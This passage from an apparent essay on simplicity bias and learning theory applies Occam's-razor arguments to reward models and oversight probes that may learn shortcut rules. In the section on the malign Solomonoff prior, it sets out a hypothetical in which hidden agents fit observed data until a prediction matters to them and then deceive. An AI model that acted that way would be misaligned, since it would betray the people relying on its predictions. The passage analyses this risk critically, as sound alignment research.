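where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The fair coin has none, and the coin of unknown bias has one. If 7 of 10 flips land heads, the best-fitting bias makes the result 2.3 times as probable, a gain of 0.8 units, which is too small to cover the penalty of 1. If 8 land heads, the gain is 1.9 units, and the criterion favors the unknown bias.

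Forster and Sober (1994) brought Akaike's result to philosophers' attention and argued that it changes the old problem of fitting curves. The result lets a scientist estimate from the data how accurately each family of curves will predict. Simplicity then matters because it is evidence about predictive accuracy. On the traditional view, by contrast, the data cannot determine a curve's form, so a scientist has to rely on prior probabilities, a background theory or a bare preference for simplicity.

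The hypothesis that predicts best can differ from the one that is most probably true. Suppose 530 of 1,000 coin flips land heads. The best-fitting bias improves the log-likelihood by 1.8 units over a fair coin, which is enough for Akaike's criterion to favor the unknown bias. The Bayesian comparison still favors the fair coin, by about 4 to 1. They disagree because the Bayesian comparison measures which hypothesis is more probable, while Akaike's criterion estimates which will predict further flips with less loss.

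Forster and Sober themselves raised a standard objection, the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, a scientist can always define a family containing only one curve, which passes through every point. This family fits perfectly and has no adjustable parameters, so it gets the best possible score, however complicated the curve is. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (2022) argues that trading fit against simplicity works only among families that a scientist has some reason, independent of the current data, to consider. The Occam bound needs a similar restriction, because a developer who designs the description language after seeing the labels can give any rule a one-bit description.

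The philosopher John Norton goes further in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), arguing that there is "no epistemically potent, universal principle of parsimony". In his view, scientists who appeal to simplicity are relying on background facts about their subject. Fitting a straight line before a quadratic curve is sensible if the processes that produce straight lines are stronger or more common in that field. This preference also depends on measuring the right quantities, since a straight line in one variable can be a complicated curve in another. Norton adds that Akaike's criterion assumes that some hypothesis in the family under test produced the data.

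Norton's account fits the results on activation functions well. The best strength of simplicity preference differed between photographs, tables and arithmetic, as one would expect if the preference works by matching facts about each kind of data. Few philosophers now think that Akaike's result explains scientific preferences in general. For example, it does not help explain why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus to Ptolemy, as Sterkenburg (2026) notes in a sequel also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*.

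### Fewer changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly argues that preferring simple theories helps an inquirer reach the truth with the fewest changes of mind. He does not claim that simple theories are more probable or predict better.

Suppose physicists want to know how many kinds of particle an experiment will ever reveal. The number is finite, but a new kind could appear at any time. One method is to always answer with the number seen so far. If the true number is 3, a physicist using this method changes the answer three times and then keeps it forever.

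Suppose a second physicist answers "one" before any particle has appeared. If none ever appears, this physicist must eventually switch to "zero" to reach the truth. But a particle could appear just after the switch, forcing a switch back to "one". The second physicist would then have changed answers twice, and the first only once. The same can happen to anyone who answers with more kinds than the data have shown. Giving the simplest answer that fits the data is therefore what Kelly calls "the straightest possible path to the truth", because it keeps the worst-case number of changes as low as possible for each possible true number.

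The argument assumes that complexity produces effects that the data will eventually reveal, and that the inquirer is committed to finding the truth in the end. It gives no reason to believe the current answer and sets no limit on how long the inquirer might have to wait before the answer changes for the last time. Norton counts it as a pragmatic argument about searching efficiently. Sterkenburg agrees that it is partly pragmatic, because finding the truth quickly is a different goal from finding it.

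For an oversight model, the main problem is how long it could take to correct a wrong rule. A reward model that had learned to prefer the longer answer would need to change its rule only once, after seeing a short correct answer. But data collected the same way as its training data would never contain one.

### Simplicity as a means to a guarantee

Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, gives the most careful recent defense. In his "core argument", he accepts Herrmann's and Pearl's point that the mathematics gives no advantage to short rules as such. He measures the simplicity of a whole class of rules by its capacity, or VC dimension, which stays the same when the rules are redescribed in another language. The VC dimension can also differ sharply from the number of parameters. For example, the waves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because a suitable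 α can match any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points.

The argument builds on a central theorem of statistical learning theory. Consider a learner that simply picks the rule with the fewest training errors from some class. If the class has a finite VC dimension d, then with enough examples, two things hold with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the data come from. Every rule's training error is within ε of its true error, and the rule that the learner picks is almost as good as the best in the class. The number of examples this takes grows in proportion to

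(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

With δ = 0.05, a class of VC dimension 100 requires about eight times as many examples as a class of VC dimension 10 for the same guarantee. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples guarantees either result for every distribution.

Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants these guarantees should keep the class of rules simple. This means-ends argument does not assume that the truth is simple, and it does not show that the best rule in a simple class predicts well. A class containing only one rule has dimension 0 and the strongest guarantees, but it leaves nothing to learn. Developers have to use their knowledge of the subject to limit how much they simplify the class, and that knowledge is often too weak to justify a small one. Deep learning in particular uses very large classes.

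The 2026 sequel extends the argument to this situation. The developer divides a large class into a sequence of smaller ones, usually of increasing capacity, and gives each a weight in advance. The learner then minimizes the training error plus a penalty that grows with

√((d_n + ln(1/w_n) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where d_n is the VC dimension of the nth class and w_n is its weight. A rule from a complex class has to fit the data well enough to make up for its larger penalty. This is a form of regularization, though the penalty is on the capacity of the class and not on the size of the weights.

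Whether this procedure improves the guarantee depends on how complex the best rule is. In 2022 Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared the penalty with plain error minimization in a "simple world" and a "complex world", and obtained better guarantees with the penalty in the first and without it in the second. Sterkenburg argues that the possible gain is still much larger than the possible loss. With 100 nested classes of dimensions 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05, the penalty reduces the error term in the guarantee by about 44 percent if the best rule is in the class of dimension 25. If only the class of dimension 100 contains the best rule, the error term grows by about 2 percent. In this example, the guarantee improves for 95 of the 100 classes.

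A developer whose sequence of classes poorly matches the problem also gets some warning. Training errors in the simpler classes are a good guide to true errors, so high training errors there suggest that those classes contain no good rule. If the learner picks a rule from a very complex class, that also suggests a poor match. Either result is a reason to start again with different classes.

An experiment by Goldblum and colleagues shows the same trade-off. They fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the square of each term's degree. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as a low-degree one when data were scarce, and at least as well as an unpenalized high-degree one when data were plentiful. A single flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity could therefore replace two specialized ones.

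Sterkenburg partly answers Norton by arguing that a method can be sensible even when no one knows whether the truth is simple, just as insurance can be sensible for someone who does not expect a fire. But how much the method helps depends on whether the developer's ordering of the classes matches the problem, and the theory does not specify how to choose that ordering.

The argument also has gaps. Sterkenburg proves that plain error minimization cannot provide a weaker but related guarantee for classes of infinite capacity, but has not ruled out every other method that lacks an explicit penalty. Cross-validation, which compares rules on data held back from training, might work as well. The argument is also not meant to cover early stopping or to explain why very large networks generalize well with no regularizer. The experiments with random weights suggest that such networks have a built-in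 preference for simple functions, but the VC dimension of a class does not reflect this preference, because it depends on every function the network could compute, however improbable.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any general argument for simplicity. David Wolpert, who proved one of the best-known versions in 1996, gave equal weight to every possible way of labeling a set of cases. Averaged over all these labelings, every learner gets 50 percent of unseen yes-or-no cases right. This is because, for any labeling on which a prediction about an unseen case is correct, there is another that agrees on all the training data but reverses the label of that case. A learner that always preferred the most complicated rule would therefore do as well on average as one that preferred the simplest.

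Domingos used these theorems to argue against the claim that simpler rules make fewer errors, because for every domain where the simpler rule is more accurate, there is another where the more complex rule is. Sterkenburg accepts this as a proof that no learner is good in all circumstances, but points out that it does not refute the core argument, whose guarantees are relative to a class of hypotheses that the developer has already chosen.

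Goldblum and colleagues reject the theorems' relevance more directly. Giving every labeling the same weight amounts to assuming that data are almost always random noise. A random string of bits, whatever its length, has at most about a one in 500,000 chance of being compressible by 20 bits or more. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets, most of the labels compressed well, even after counting the bits needed to store the network and the code to run it. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that these labels were random.

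They also tested whether an image-recognition network's preference for simplicity is useful on data other than images. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained the network on these images. The network's design assumes that neighboring pixels are related. That assumption made no sense for these tables, but the network still predicted well. A version of the Occam bound, based on how far the trained network could be compressed, accounted for most of its accuracy.

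Language models also favor simplicity. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and larger versions favored the simple sequences more strongly. Untrained copies of GPT-2 favored simple sequences too, much as in the experiments by Teney and colleagues. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data and neural networks lean toward simplicity in similar ways, and that this is why one kind of network can do well in many fields.

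The reply answers the theorems convincingly, since there is no reason to expect developers to meet all possible labelings equally often. But it relies on an observation about the world, so it doesn't justify simplicity by mathematics alone. The observation may also be somewhat biased, because researchers collect and share datasets on which learning has a chance of working. Richard Duda and colleagues suggest in a well-known textbook that people tend to ignore problems for which Occam's razor fails.

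The larger difficulty for oversight is that the intended rule may not be the one that compresses the labels best, even when the labels are highly compressible, as they are in the quiz about capitals.

### What the guarantees leave out

The Occam bound and Sterkenburg's guarantees both depend on the i.i.d. assumption. In the counting argument, the chance that a bad rule fits m examples is (1 − ε)^m only if the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The bound also limits only the average error on further draws from that distribution. Suppose a probe is wrong on every prompt of one kind and right on all others. If that kind makes up 1 percent of the training distribution but 40 percent of the cases in use, the probe's error rate rises from 1 percent to 40 percent. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only the training distribution.

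Experts disagree about how often the assumption is realistic. The statistician Peter Grünwald thinks it may hold quite well in some situations, while his fellow statistician Glenn Shafer is more skeptical. Sterkenburg notes that a distribution shift makes the definition of true error unstable. The reply to the no-free-lunch theorems does not help either, because Goldblum and colleagues explicitly separate learning problems on which a learner does badly from test cases that come from a different distribution.

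Kelly raised a version of this problem against statistical defenses of simplicity long before anyone trained a language model with a reward model. The guarantees in those defenses apply to passive prediction, but people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the distribution the data came from. Training a language model on a reward model's scores changes the distribution of responses, so a guarantee about the responses that raters compared does not carry over to those the language model writes afterward.

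Even without any shift, the guarantees concern agreement with the labels, not with what the developers meant. Statistical learning theory assumes that a single unknown distribution produces both the cases and their labels, and it defines a rule's true error as how often the rule disagrees with a label drawn from that distribution. If human checkers supply the labels and are wrong 5 percent of the time, a rule that is always correct has a true error of 5 percent, while a rule that reproduces the checkers' verdicts, including their mistakes, has a true error of 0.

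In the example of the quiz about capitals, the length rule takes 400 bits, so the Occam bound puts its error at 28 percent at most, given 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The rule "prefer the correct answer" takes about 31,000 bits without a pretrained model, and would need about 77,000 examples for the same bound. If the developers collected 100,000 examples in the same way, the bound for the length rule would fall to 0.3 percent. That bound would be accurate, since the longer answer would still match the labels. Neither of Sterkenburg's warning signs would appear, because the length rule belongs to a very simple class and makes no training errors.

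## How simplicity depends on the language of description

In the quiz about capitals, the length rule takes 400 bits to describe and the correctness rule about 31,000, but only in a language that can express word counting briefly and has no stored list of capitals. A language with different basic terms could make the correctness rule the shorter one. If no language is the right one for measuring simplicity, "choose the simplest rule that fits" is incomplete advice until someone picks a language.

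### Goodman's "grue"

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem with an invented word, "grue". For some future time t, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that any emerald first examined after t will be blue.

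The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains how Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", which applies to an object if it is examined before t and is blue, or is not examined before t and is green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so for that speaker the definition of "green" mentions a time. The definitions have the same form in both vocabularies, so their form gives no reason to prefer either one.

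The same construction works for the quiz. Let P pick the longer answer, except on questions about Peru, where it picks the correct one. Let Q pick the correct answer, except on questions about Peru, where it picks the longer one. In a language whose basic terms are P and Q, the odd rule about Peru is just "prefer P", while the plain length rule becomes "prefer P unless the question is about Peru, and then prefer Q".

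Sterkenburg prefers the VC dimension because it does not depend on the language of description. However, it ranks whole classes of rules, so it gives no basis for choosing between two rules in the same class that both fit the data.

### The invariance theorem

Computer scientists have tried to limit the problem by measuring length in a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x, where U is a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other. For any two universal computers U and V, the invariance theorem holds that

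|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

where c depends on U and V but not on x. The proof is short. Because V is universal, someone can write an interpreter that lets it run programs meant for U. Putting this interpreter in front of U's shortest program for x gives a program for x that runs on V, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same reasoning works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

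For long sequences, the constant hardly matters. If c is 100,000 bits and x is a billion bits long, the two measurements differ by at most a ten-thousandth of a bit for each bit of x. But this holds only if we fix the two computers before looking at longer and longer sequences. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for a single given sequence, someone who chooses the computers afterward can make the difference "literally anything".

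As with a single sequence, a comparison between two rules can depend on the language. Suppose one rule takes 400 bits on U and another takes 700. By the theorem, the first could take up to 400 + c bits on V and the second as few as 700 − c. If c is more than 150 bits, about 19 characters of code, the second rule may be shorter on V. In the quiz the gap is 30,600 bits, so c would have to exceed 15,300 bits, or about two kilobytes, to reverse the order. A language with a built-in table of capitals differs from an ordinary one by more than that, and it would close most of the gap.

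More data helps only if one of the rules makes mistakes, because correcting enough wrong labels takes more bits than any constant difference between languages. When both rules predict every label, the choice between them depends on the description language, whether the developers have 1,000 examples or 10 million.

### Solomonoff's prior and Occam's razor

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a method of prediction. Imagine feeding a universal computer a program made of coin flips. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so the prior probability of a sequence x is

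M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the shortest-form programs p whose output begins with x

"Shortest-form" means that a program's bits are counted only until it has produced x. A program 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit by comparing M(x followed by 0) with M(x followed by 1). If some computable predictor has a weight of 2^(−1,000) in the mixture, the method's total error, measured in bits, exceeds that predictor's by at most 1,000, however long the sequence. Advocates have taken this bound as a justification of Occam's razor.

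Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) argues that the convergence guarantee for Solomonoff prediction does not justify a preference for simplicity. The guarantee holds because the mixture gives every predictor in a very broad class some positive weight, not because it gives short programs more. Mixing the same predictors with any other computable positive weights yields the same family of priors. One member of this family could give half its weight to a predictor that needs a million-bit program on the universal computer U but only a very short one on some other universal computer. Sterkenburg concludes that the apparent preference for simplicity is actually an assumption that a computer could generate the patterns in the data.

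No program can compute Solomonoff's method, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can do the same job. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. Developers could settle for an approximation, but Sterkenburg notes that any computable method approximates Solomonoff's for a suitable choice of universal computer, so advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. Anyone who argues for one universal computer over another is arguing for a particular inductive bias and has to defend that bias.

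Sterkenburg applies this to Mingard and colleagues, who found that random networks favor functions that compress well. He finds the result interesting, but thinks it identifies one bias that matches one type of compression program. It remains to be shown which data that bias suits.

### Short programs that contain agents

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior may be "malign", meaning that it might also predict badly because some of its short programs contain agents with aims of their own. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length.

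Suppose people use the prior to predict a camera's readings and base important decisions on the predictions. The intended kind of program simulates our physics and then specifies where in the universe the camera is. Other short programs simulate other universes. Very simple laws can produce rich behavior, as in Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by a few rules. Agents with preferences might therefore evolve in some of these universes. If they worked out that someone elsewhere was relying on the prior, they could make their universe's output match the camera's readings until a prediction mattered to them, and then change the output.

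Such a program might be shorter than the honest one because it doesn't have to specify the camera's location, which the agents would find for themselves. If the laws take 1,000 bits in both programs, locating the camera takes 500, and locating the agents' output takes 300, the agents' program gets 2^200 times the weight of the honest one. Both programs fit all the past data, so further readings leave this ratio unchanged until the agents act.

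These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether the agents' program would really be shorter. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* expresses doubt that the argument makes sense at all. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, gives it some credence after earlier doubts. Solomonoff's prior ignores the fact that a predictor is part of the world and runs on a computer there. Wyeth thinks such agents may be able to exploit this, but he still has many reservations about the argument.

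A comment on Wyeth's post replies that any real system would limit the length and running time of its programs, and that a version of the error guarantee survives these limits. If an efficient honest predictor takes 1,500 bits, the agents could cause at most about 1,500 bits' worth of extra error in total. That is reassuring for routine forecasts, but the guarantee doesn't account for how much depends on each prediction. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers people who use the prior to predict what someone will conclude after a year of thought in a sealed room, where one wrong prediction could be enough to cause serious harm.

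A tight limit on running time would also exclude programs that simulate whole universes, and no probe or reward model is large enough to contain one. The argument matters for oversight models mainly because it implies that even a perfect preference for short programs might not select the honest program.

### Natural properties

Facts about the world might single out a language even if mathematics does not. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. Green things resemble one another, while grue things include both green and blue ones. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists unnaturalness as one possible fault of "grue", along with its reference to a time and the way it is defined. On this view, how simple a hypothesis is depends on its length in a language whose basic terms name natural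 properties.

This gives a reason to reject "grue", but it doesn't help much with the quiz. Lewis's most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Defining "capital city" in those terms would take an enormous definition, since it involves governments and laws. Defining "longer" would require a definition of written text, which would also be long, though probably shorter than the one for "capital city". A learner also has no list of the natural properties, so even if Lewis is right about which language is best, nothing ensures that a network uses it.

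### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth splits an experimentally testable hypothesis about learners into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a small summary contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world. For example, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. The second claim is that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and the third is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones.

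Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove under what conditions one agent's concept must be available to another. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when she could also work out its value from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. This condition is necessary because Bob's variable might just be X₁ or X₂. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately qualifies. Two distant portions of the gas share the same temperature, it can be worked out from either portion, and once it is known, the details of one portion don't help predict the other.

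Such variables do not always exist. The theorem also does not limit how many bits Bob needs to compute Alice's variable from his own, so a concept can be translatable and still take many bits to translate. Widely recorded facts meet the condition much more readily than hidden ones. For example, a reader can learn from any of many separate texts that Lima is the capital of Peru. In the vault from Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment, the picture from a tampered camera does not show whether the diamond is still there, so that fact fails the condition if the picture is one of the two observations. Oversight models are most needed for hidden facts like this one. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, supplied formal proofs for several of Wentworth's earlier results but criticized the program's progress and its relevance to alignment.

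### Whether neural networks converge

The main experimental evidence for shared concepts comes from work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, they converge toward the same statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Researchers often test this with captioned images. They find each image's nearest neighbors in a vision model's activations and its caption's nearest neighbors in a language model's activations, then count how many neighbors the two sets share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to.

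Part of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairing between the two models' inputs to measure how much similarity arises by chance. Wider models score higher by chance on global measures, which compare all the inputs at once. Deeper models also score higher by chance, because they offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. After the researchers corrected for both effects, the global trend largely disappeared, but the models still agreed about which inputs were neighbors. With 10 neighbors among 1,001 inputs, chance produces an overlap of only 1 percent, so it accounts for little of that agreement.

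Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, consider global convergence an open question. They found that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend, and that the trend with language-model size kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They also examined *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which reported global agreement in the shortest network of links joining all the inputs. About 88 percent of the links that the models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbor, so this agreement was mostly local.

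Shared design may also explain some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones on a common global measure of similarity (0.864 versus 0.612). The trained models were alike mainly in how they processed inputs, and their similarity was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

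Agreement between models about which statements are neighbors is the best-supported part of the hypothesis, but developers can learn little from it about which rules are short. "Lima is the capital of Peru" and "Cusco is the capital of Peru" share almost every word, so they might be close neighbors in every model, but that would not show how easily a rule could separate the true statement from the false one. Christian and colleagues' reward models give another reason for caution, because they ranked values differently after identical training on different language models.

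### A language shaped by experience

Goodman observed that people have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, and called "green" better entrenched. When two hypotheses have equally good records but conflict, he favored the one with the better entrenched terms. This solution did not require a uniquely correct language. Pretraining gives a language model something similar to entrenchment, because concepts that helped it predict text are already available when it starts to learn from preferences.

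Entrenchment rules out the odd rule about Peru, because people have rarely used P. But "longer" and "correct" are both well entrenched. By Goodman's definitions, when two conflicting hypotheses both fit the evidence and neither has better entrenched terms, neither should be projected onto new cases. His theory correctly implies that the developers should trust neither rule yet, but a network in training cannot abstain and will settle on some rule.

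Experience is also a weaker guide when it has rarely required a model to tell two concepts apart. A language model has often had to distinguish long statements from correct ones, but it has much less often had to distinguish what is true from what every expert believes, because few texts describe cases where the two differ.

### When "is this answer true?" is a short rule

For an oversight model built on a pretrained network, the relevant language is the set of concepts the network already computes. Suppose specifying one of them takes 50 bits. If a single internal feature tracks truth on every subject, the rule "prefer the true answer" takes 50 bits. If the network instead has a separate truth-tracking feature for each of 20 subjects, the general rule takes 1,000 bits. A rule that covers only the three subjects in the training data takes 150 bits, so a preference for short rules would favor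 it even though it is useless on the other 17.

A rule can point to the answer inside the network only if the network has worked it out. If it hasn't, the rule has to include the missing knowledge or a way of finding it, and may become very long. The network may also have a compact concept of what people believe, which would make reporting those beliefs just as simple a rule. Developers therefore can't tell from the English wording whether telling the truth is a simple rule for their model. That depends on the network and can change from one subject to the next.

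## When a simplicity-seeking learner takes a shortcut and when it gives it up

Unlike the length rule in the quiz about capitals, most shortcuts sometimes fail, even on training data. A learner that prefers simple rules may start with such a shortcut and later replace it with a longer rule that predicts better. How much data this takes depends on how much longer the better rule is and how often the shortcut fails.

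### Shortcuts in trained networks

A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use the pneumonia rate there in its predictions. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped this case with many others that researchers had studied under different names. They warn that making a dataset larger rarely removes its shortcuts, because systematic biases persist even in very large datasets.

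*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how strong the preference for simple features can be. Each training image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit. Swapping the photographs at random did not affect their answers, although one of the networks could reach 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

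The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another experiment, one simple feature predicted the label 95 percent of the time, while dozens of complex features each predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 95 percent of test cases right. They fit at least 98 percent of the training examples, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions to the simple feature. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100 percent accuracy.

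Networks sometimes keep using complex features alongside a simple one. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that they did so when the simple feature predicted the label only for some subgroups. People also tend to start with a simple rule and add exceptions later. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 30 of 46 participants with a rule-based strategy used the simple rule alone, a statistically borderline majority. A curriculum that went from simple to complex weakened the bias toward the simple rule.

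### When a longer rule pays for itself

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the minimum description length principle to predict when a learner will give up a shortcut. They treat a rule as something that gives each possible label a probability. If a rule gives the actual label probability q, recording that label takes −log₂ q bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a coin flip costs 1 bit. When labels are noisy, part of this cost is unavoidable and is the same for every rule. Leaving that part out, the expected cost of N examples under a rule p is

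L(p) + N × KL(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule in bits and KL(p) is the average number of excess bits it needs per example. The name KL comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the rule's probabilities are from the true ones.

Suppose an idealized learner always chooses the rule with the lowest total, and has to choose between a shortcut s and a longer rule r that predicts better. The two cost the same when

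L(s) + N × KL(s) = L(r) + N × KL(r)

Solving for N gives the switching point:

N* = (L(r) − L(s)) / (KL(s) − KL(r))

The shortcut takes fewer bits in total until the learner has N* examples, after which the intended rule does. If the intended rule is 2,000 bits longer than the shortcut and saves 0.04 bits per example, the learner switches to it at 50,000 examples. An always-correct rule saves about that much over a shortcut that fails on 4 examples in 1,000. If the developers collect more varied data, on which the shortcut fails on about 80 examples in 1,000, the saving rises to 0.4 bits per example and the learner switches at 5,000 examples.

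The term N × KL(s) is roughly the number of bits needed to list the shortcut's mistakes. If a shortcut fails on 10 of 1,000 examples, KL(s) is about 0.08 bits per example, so the term is about 80 bits, roughly enough to record which 10 examples it gets wrong. A simplicity-seeking learner prefers the longer rule once this list would take more bits than the longer rule adds.

This explains why a larger dataset may leave a shortcut in place. More examples help only if some contradict the shortcut. In the quiz about capitals, the correctness rule is 30,600 bits longer than the length rule, and the length rule never fails, so the learner never switches. If the correct answer were the shorter one in a tenth of the examples, the learner would switch after about 65,000 examples. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can make the switch happen earlier, because a pretrained model already contains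 much of what a complex rule needs. If pretraining cut the difference to 1,000 bits, about 2,100 examples would be enough.

The formula may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks learned the complex features only after the simple one was removed. The simple feature gave no information about the label on a tenth of the examples, so a learner using it needs an average of 0.1 bits per example to encode the labels. A learner with no feature needs 1 bit per example. A complex rule that takes 5,000 bits to describe would therefore shorten the total description after about 5,000 examples if the simple feature were unavailable, but only after about 50,000 if it were available. With a training set between those sizes, the learner would prefer the complex rule only if the simple feature were removed.

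### When more data leads away from the intended rule

An unintended rule sometimes predicts the training labels better than the intended one. Suppose two firms supply the comparisons for a reward model, and the raters at one like formal answers while the raters at the other like casual ones. The designers want the model to ignore tone. A longer rule could use quirks of the prompts to identify which firm supplied a comparison, then adjust its scores to match that firm's taste. It would predict the labels better than the intended rule, but its adjustments would be useless or harmful on prompts from other sources.

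With some invented numbers, the cheapest rule changes twice as the data grow:

| Rule | Length in bits | Excess bits per example | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 20,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 500 | 0.45 | 950 | 9,500 | 450,500 |
| Intended rule | 2,500 | 0.05 | 2,550 | 3,500 | 52,500 |
| Adjust for each firm's taste | 12,500 | 0 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 |

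The learner switches from the length rule to the intended rule at 5,000 examples, and from the intended rule to the firm-specific one at 200,000. Marty and colleagues describe the same pattern for data from a mixture of environments, meaning sources or conditions in which a feature may relate to the label differently. Before the first switch, a preference for simplicity leads the learner to a shortcut. Between the two switches, the same preference keeps the learner on the intended rule, because the environment-specific rule is too complex for that amount of data to justify. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of training data can therefore work as a form of regularization.

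Such a range may not exist. If the firm-specific rule needed only 3,000 bits and the length rule needed only 0.09 bits per example, the learner would switch directly from the length rule to the firm-specific one at about 28,000 examples, because the intended rule would never need the fewest bits in total.

Developers would also find it hard to tell where they are in this range, because accuracy on held-out data of the same kind keeps improving past the upper limit. It improves because the environment-specific rule predicts those labels better.

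### The colored-digit experiments

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was below 5. Each digit was red or green, and each image came from one of two environments. In the first, green meant "below 5" and red meant "5 or above". In the second, the meanings were reversed.

One experiment put three quarters of the images in the first environment, so color alone gave the right answer 75 percent of the time, while the shape of the digit always gave it. Small neural networks relied on color when they had few training images and on shape when they had more. The theory predicts this switch from a shortcut to a longer, more accurate rule.

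Another experiment tested whether networks keep relying on shape as the amount of data grows. The researchers divided the images equally between the environments, so color alone did not predict the label, and reversed 15 percent of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85 percent of the time. They also added a watermark to one column of pixels, drawn from 50 random patterns for each environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment, work out how color related to the label there, and predict every label, including the reversed ones. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they shifted to the combination of watermark and color, which would fail in an environment with new watermarks.

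To predict the switching points, the researchers estimated the length of each rule with prequential coding, which measures a learner's loss while it is still learning. They shuffled every feature except one, trained a network on the first few examples, and recorded how many bits it needed to encode the labels of the next block. They then trained a fresh network on all the examples so far, and repeated this with increasingly large blocks. The estimated length of the rule is the total number of bits used beyond what the fully trained network would need. If the networks use 0.5 extra bits on each of the first 1,000 examples, 0.1 extra bits on each of the next 5,000, and none after that, the estimated length is 1,000 bits.

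To find the observed switching points, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. They counted a network as having switched when shuffling the second feature reduced accuracy more than shuffling the first. Predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across experiments with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks. Networks switched to shape earlier when color was less reliable, and adding watermark patterns delayed the switch away from the watermark.

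The agreement is impressive. It shows that the speed at which networks learn each feature alone, along with how well each feature predicts the labels, can be used to forecast which one they will use when both are present. This would be useful to developers who have a particular shortcut in mind. But the comparison is partly between two measures of learning, because prequential coding counts a rule as short if this kind of network learns it quickly. The result therefore does not show that networks prefer rules with short descriptions in some other language.

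Marty and colleagues also list several limits. Their theory compares rules that use entirely separate features, while real tasks usually have many interacting features that each partly predict the label. The theory also predicts a sudden switch between rules, but real networks switched gradually and used a mixture in between. The networks had only two hidden layers, because measuring rule length requires training a new network for each point on the learning curve. No one has yet located a switching point for a reward model built on a large language model.

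### Shortcuts that fail on longer inputs

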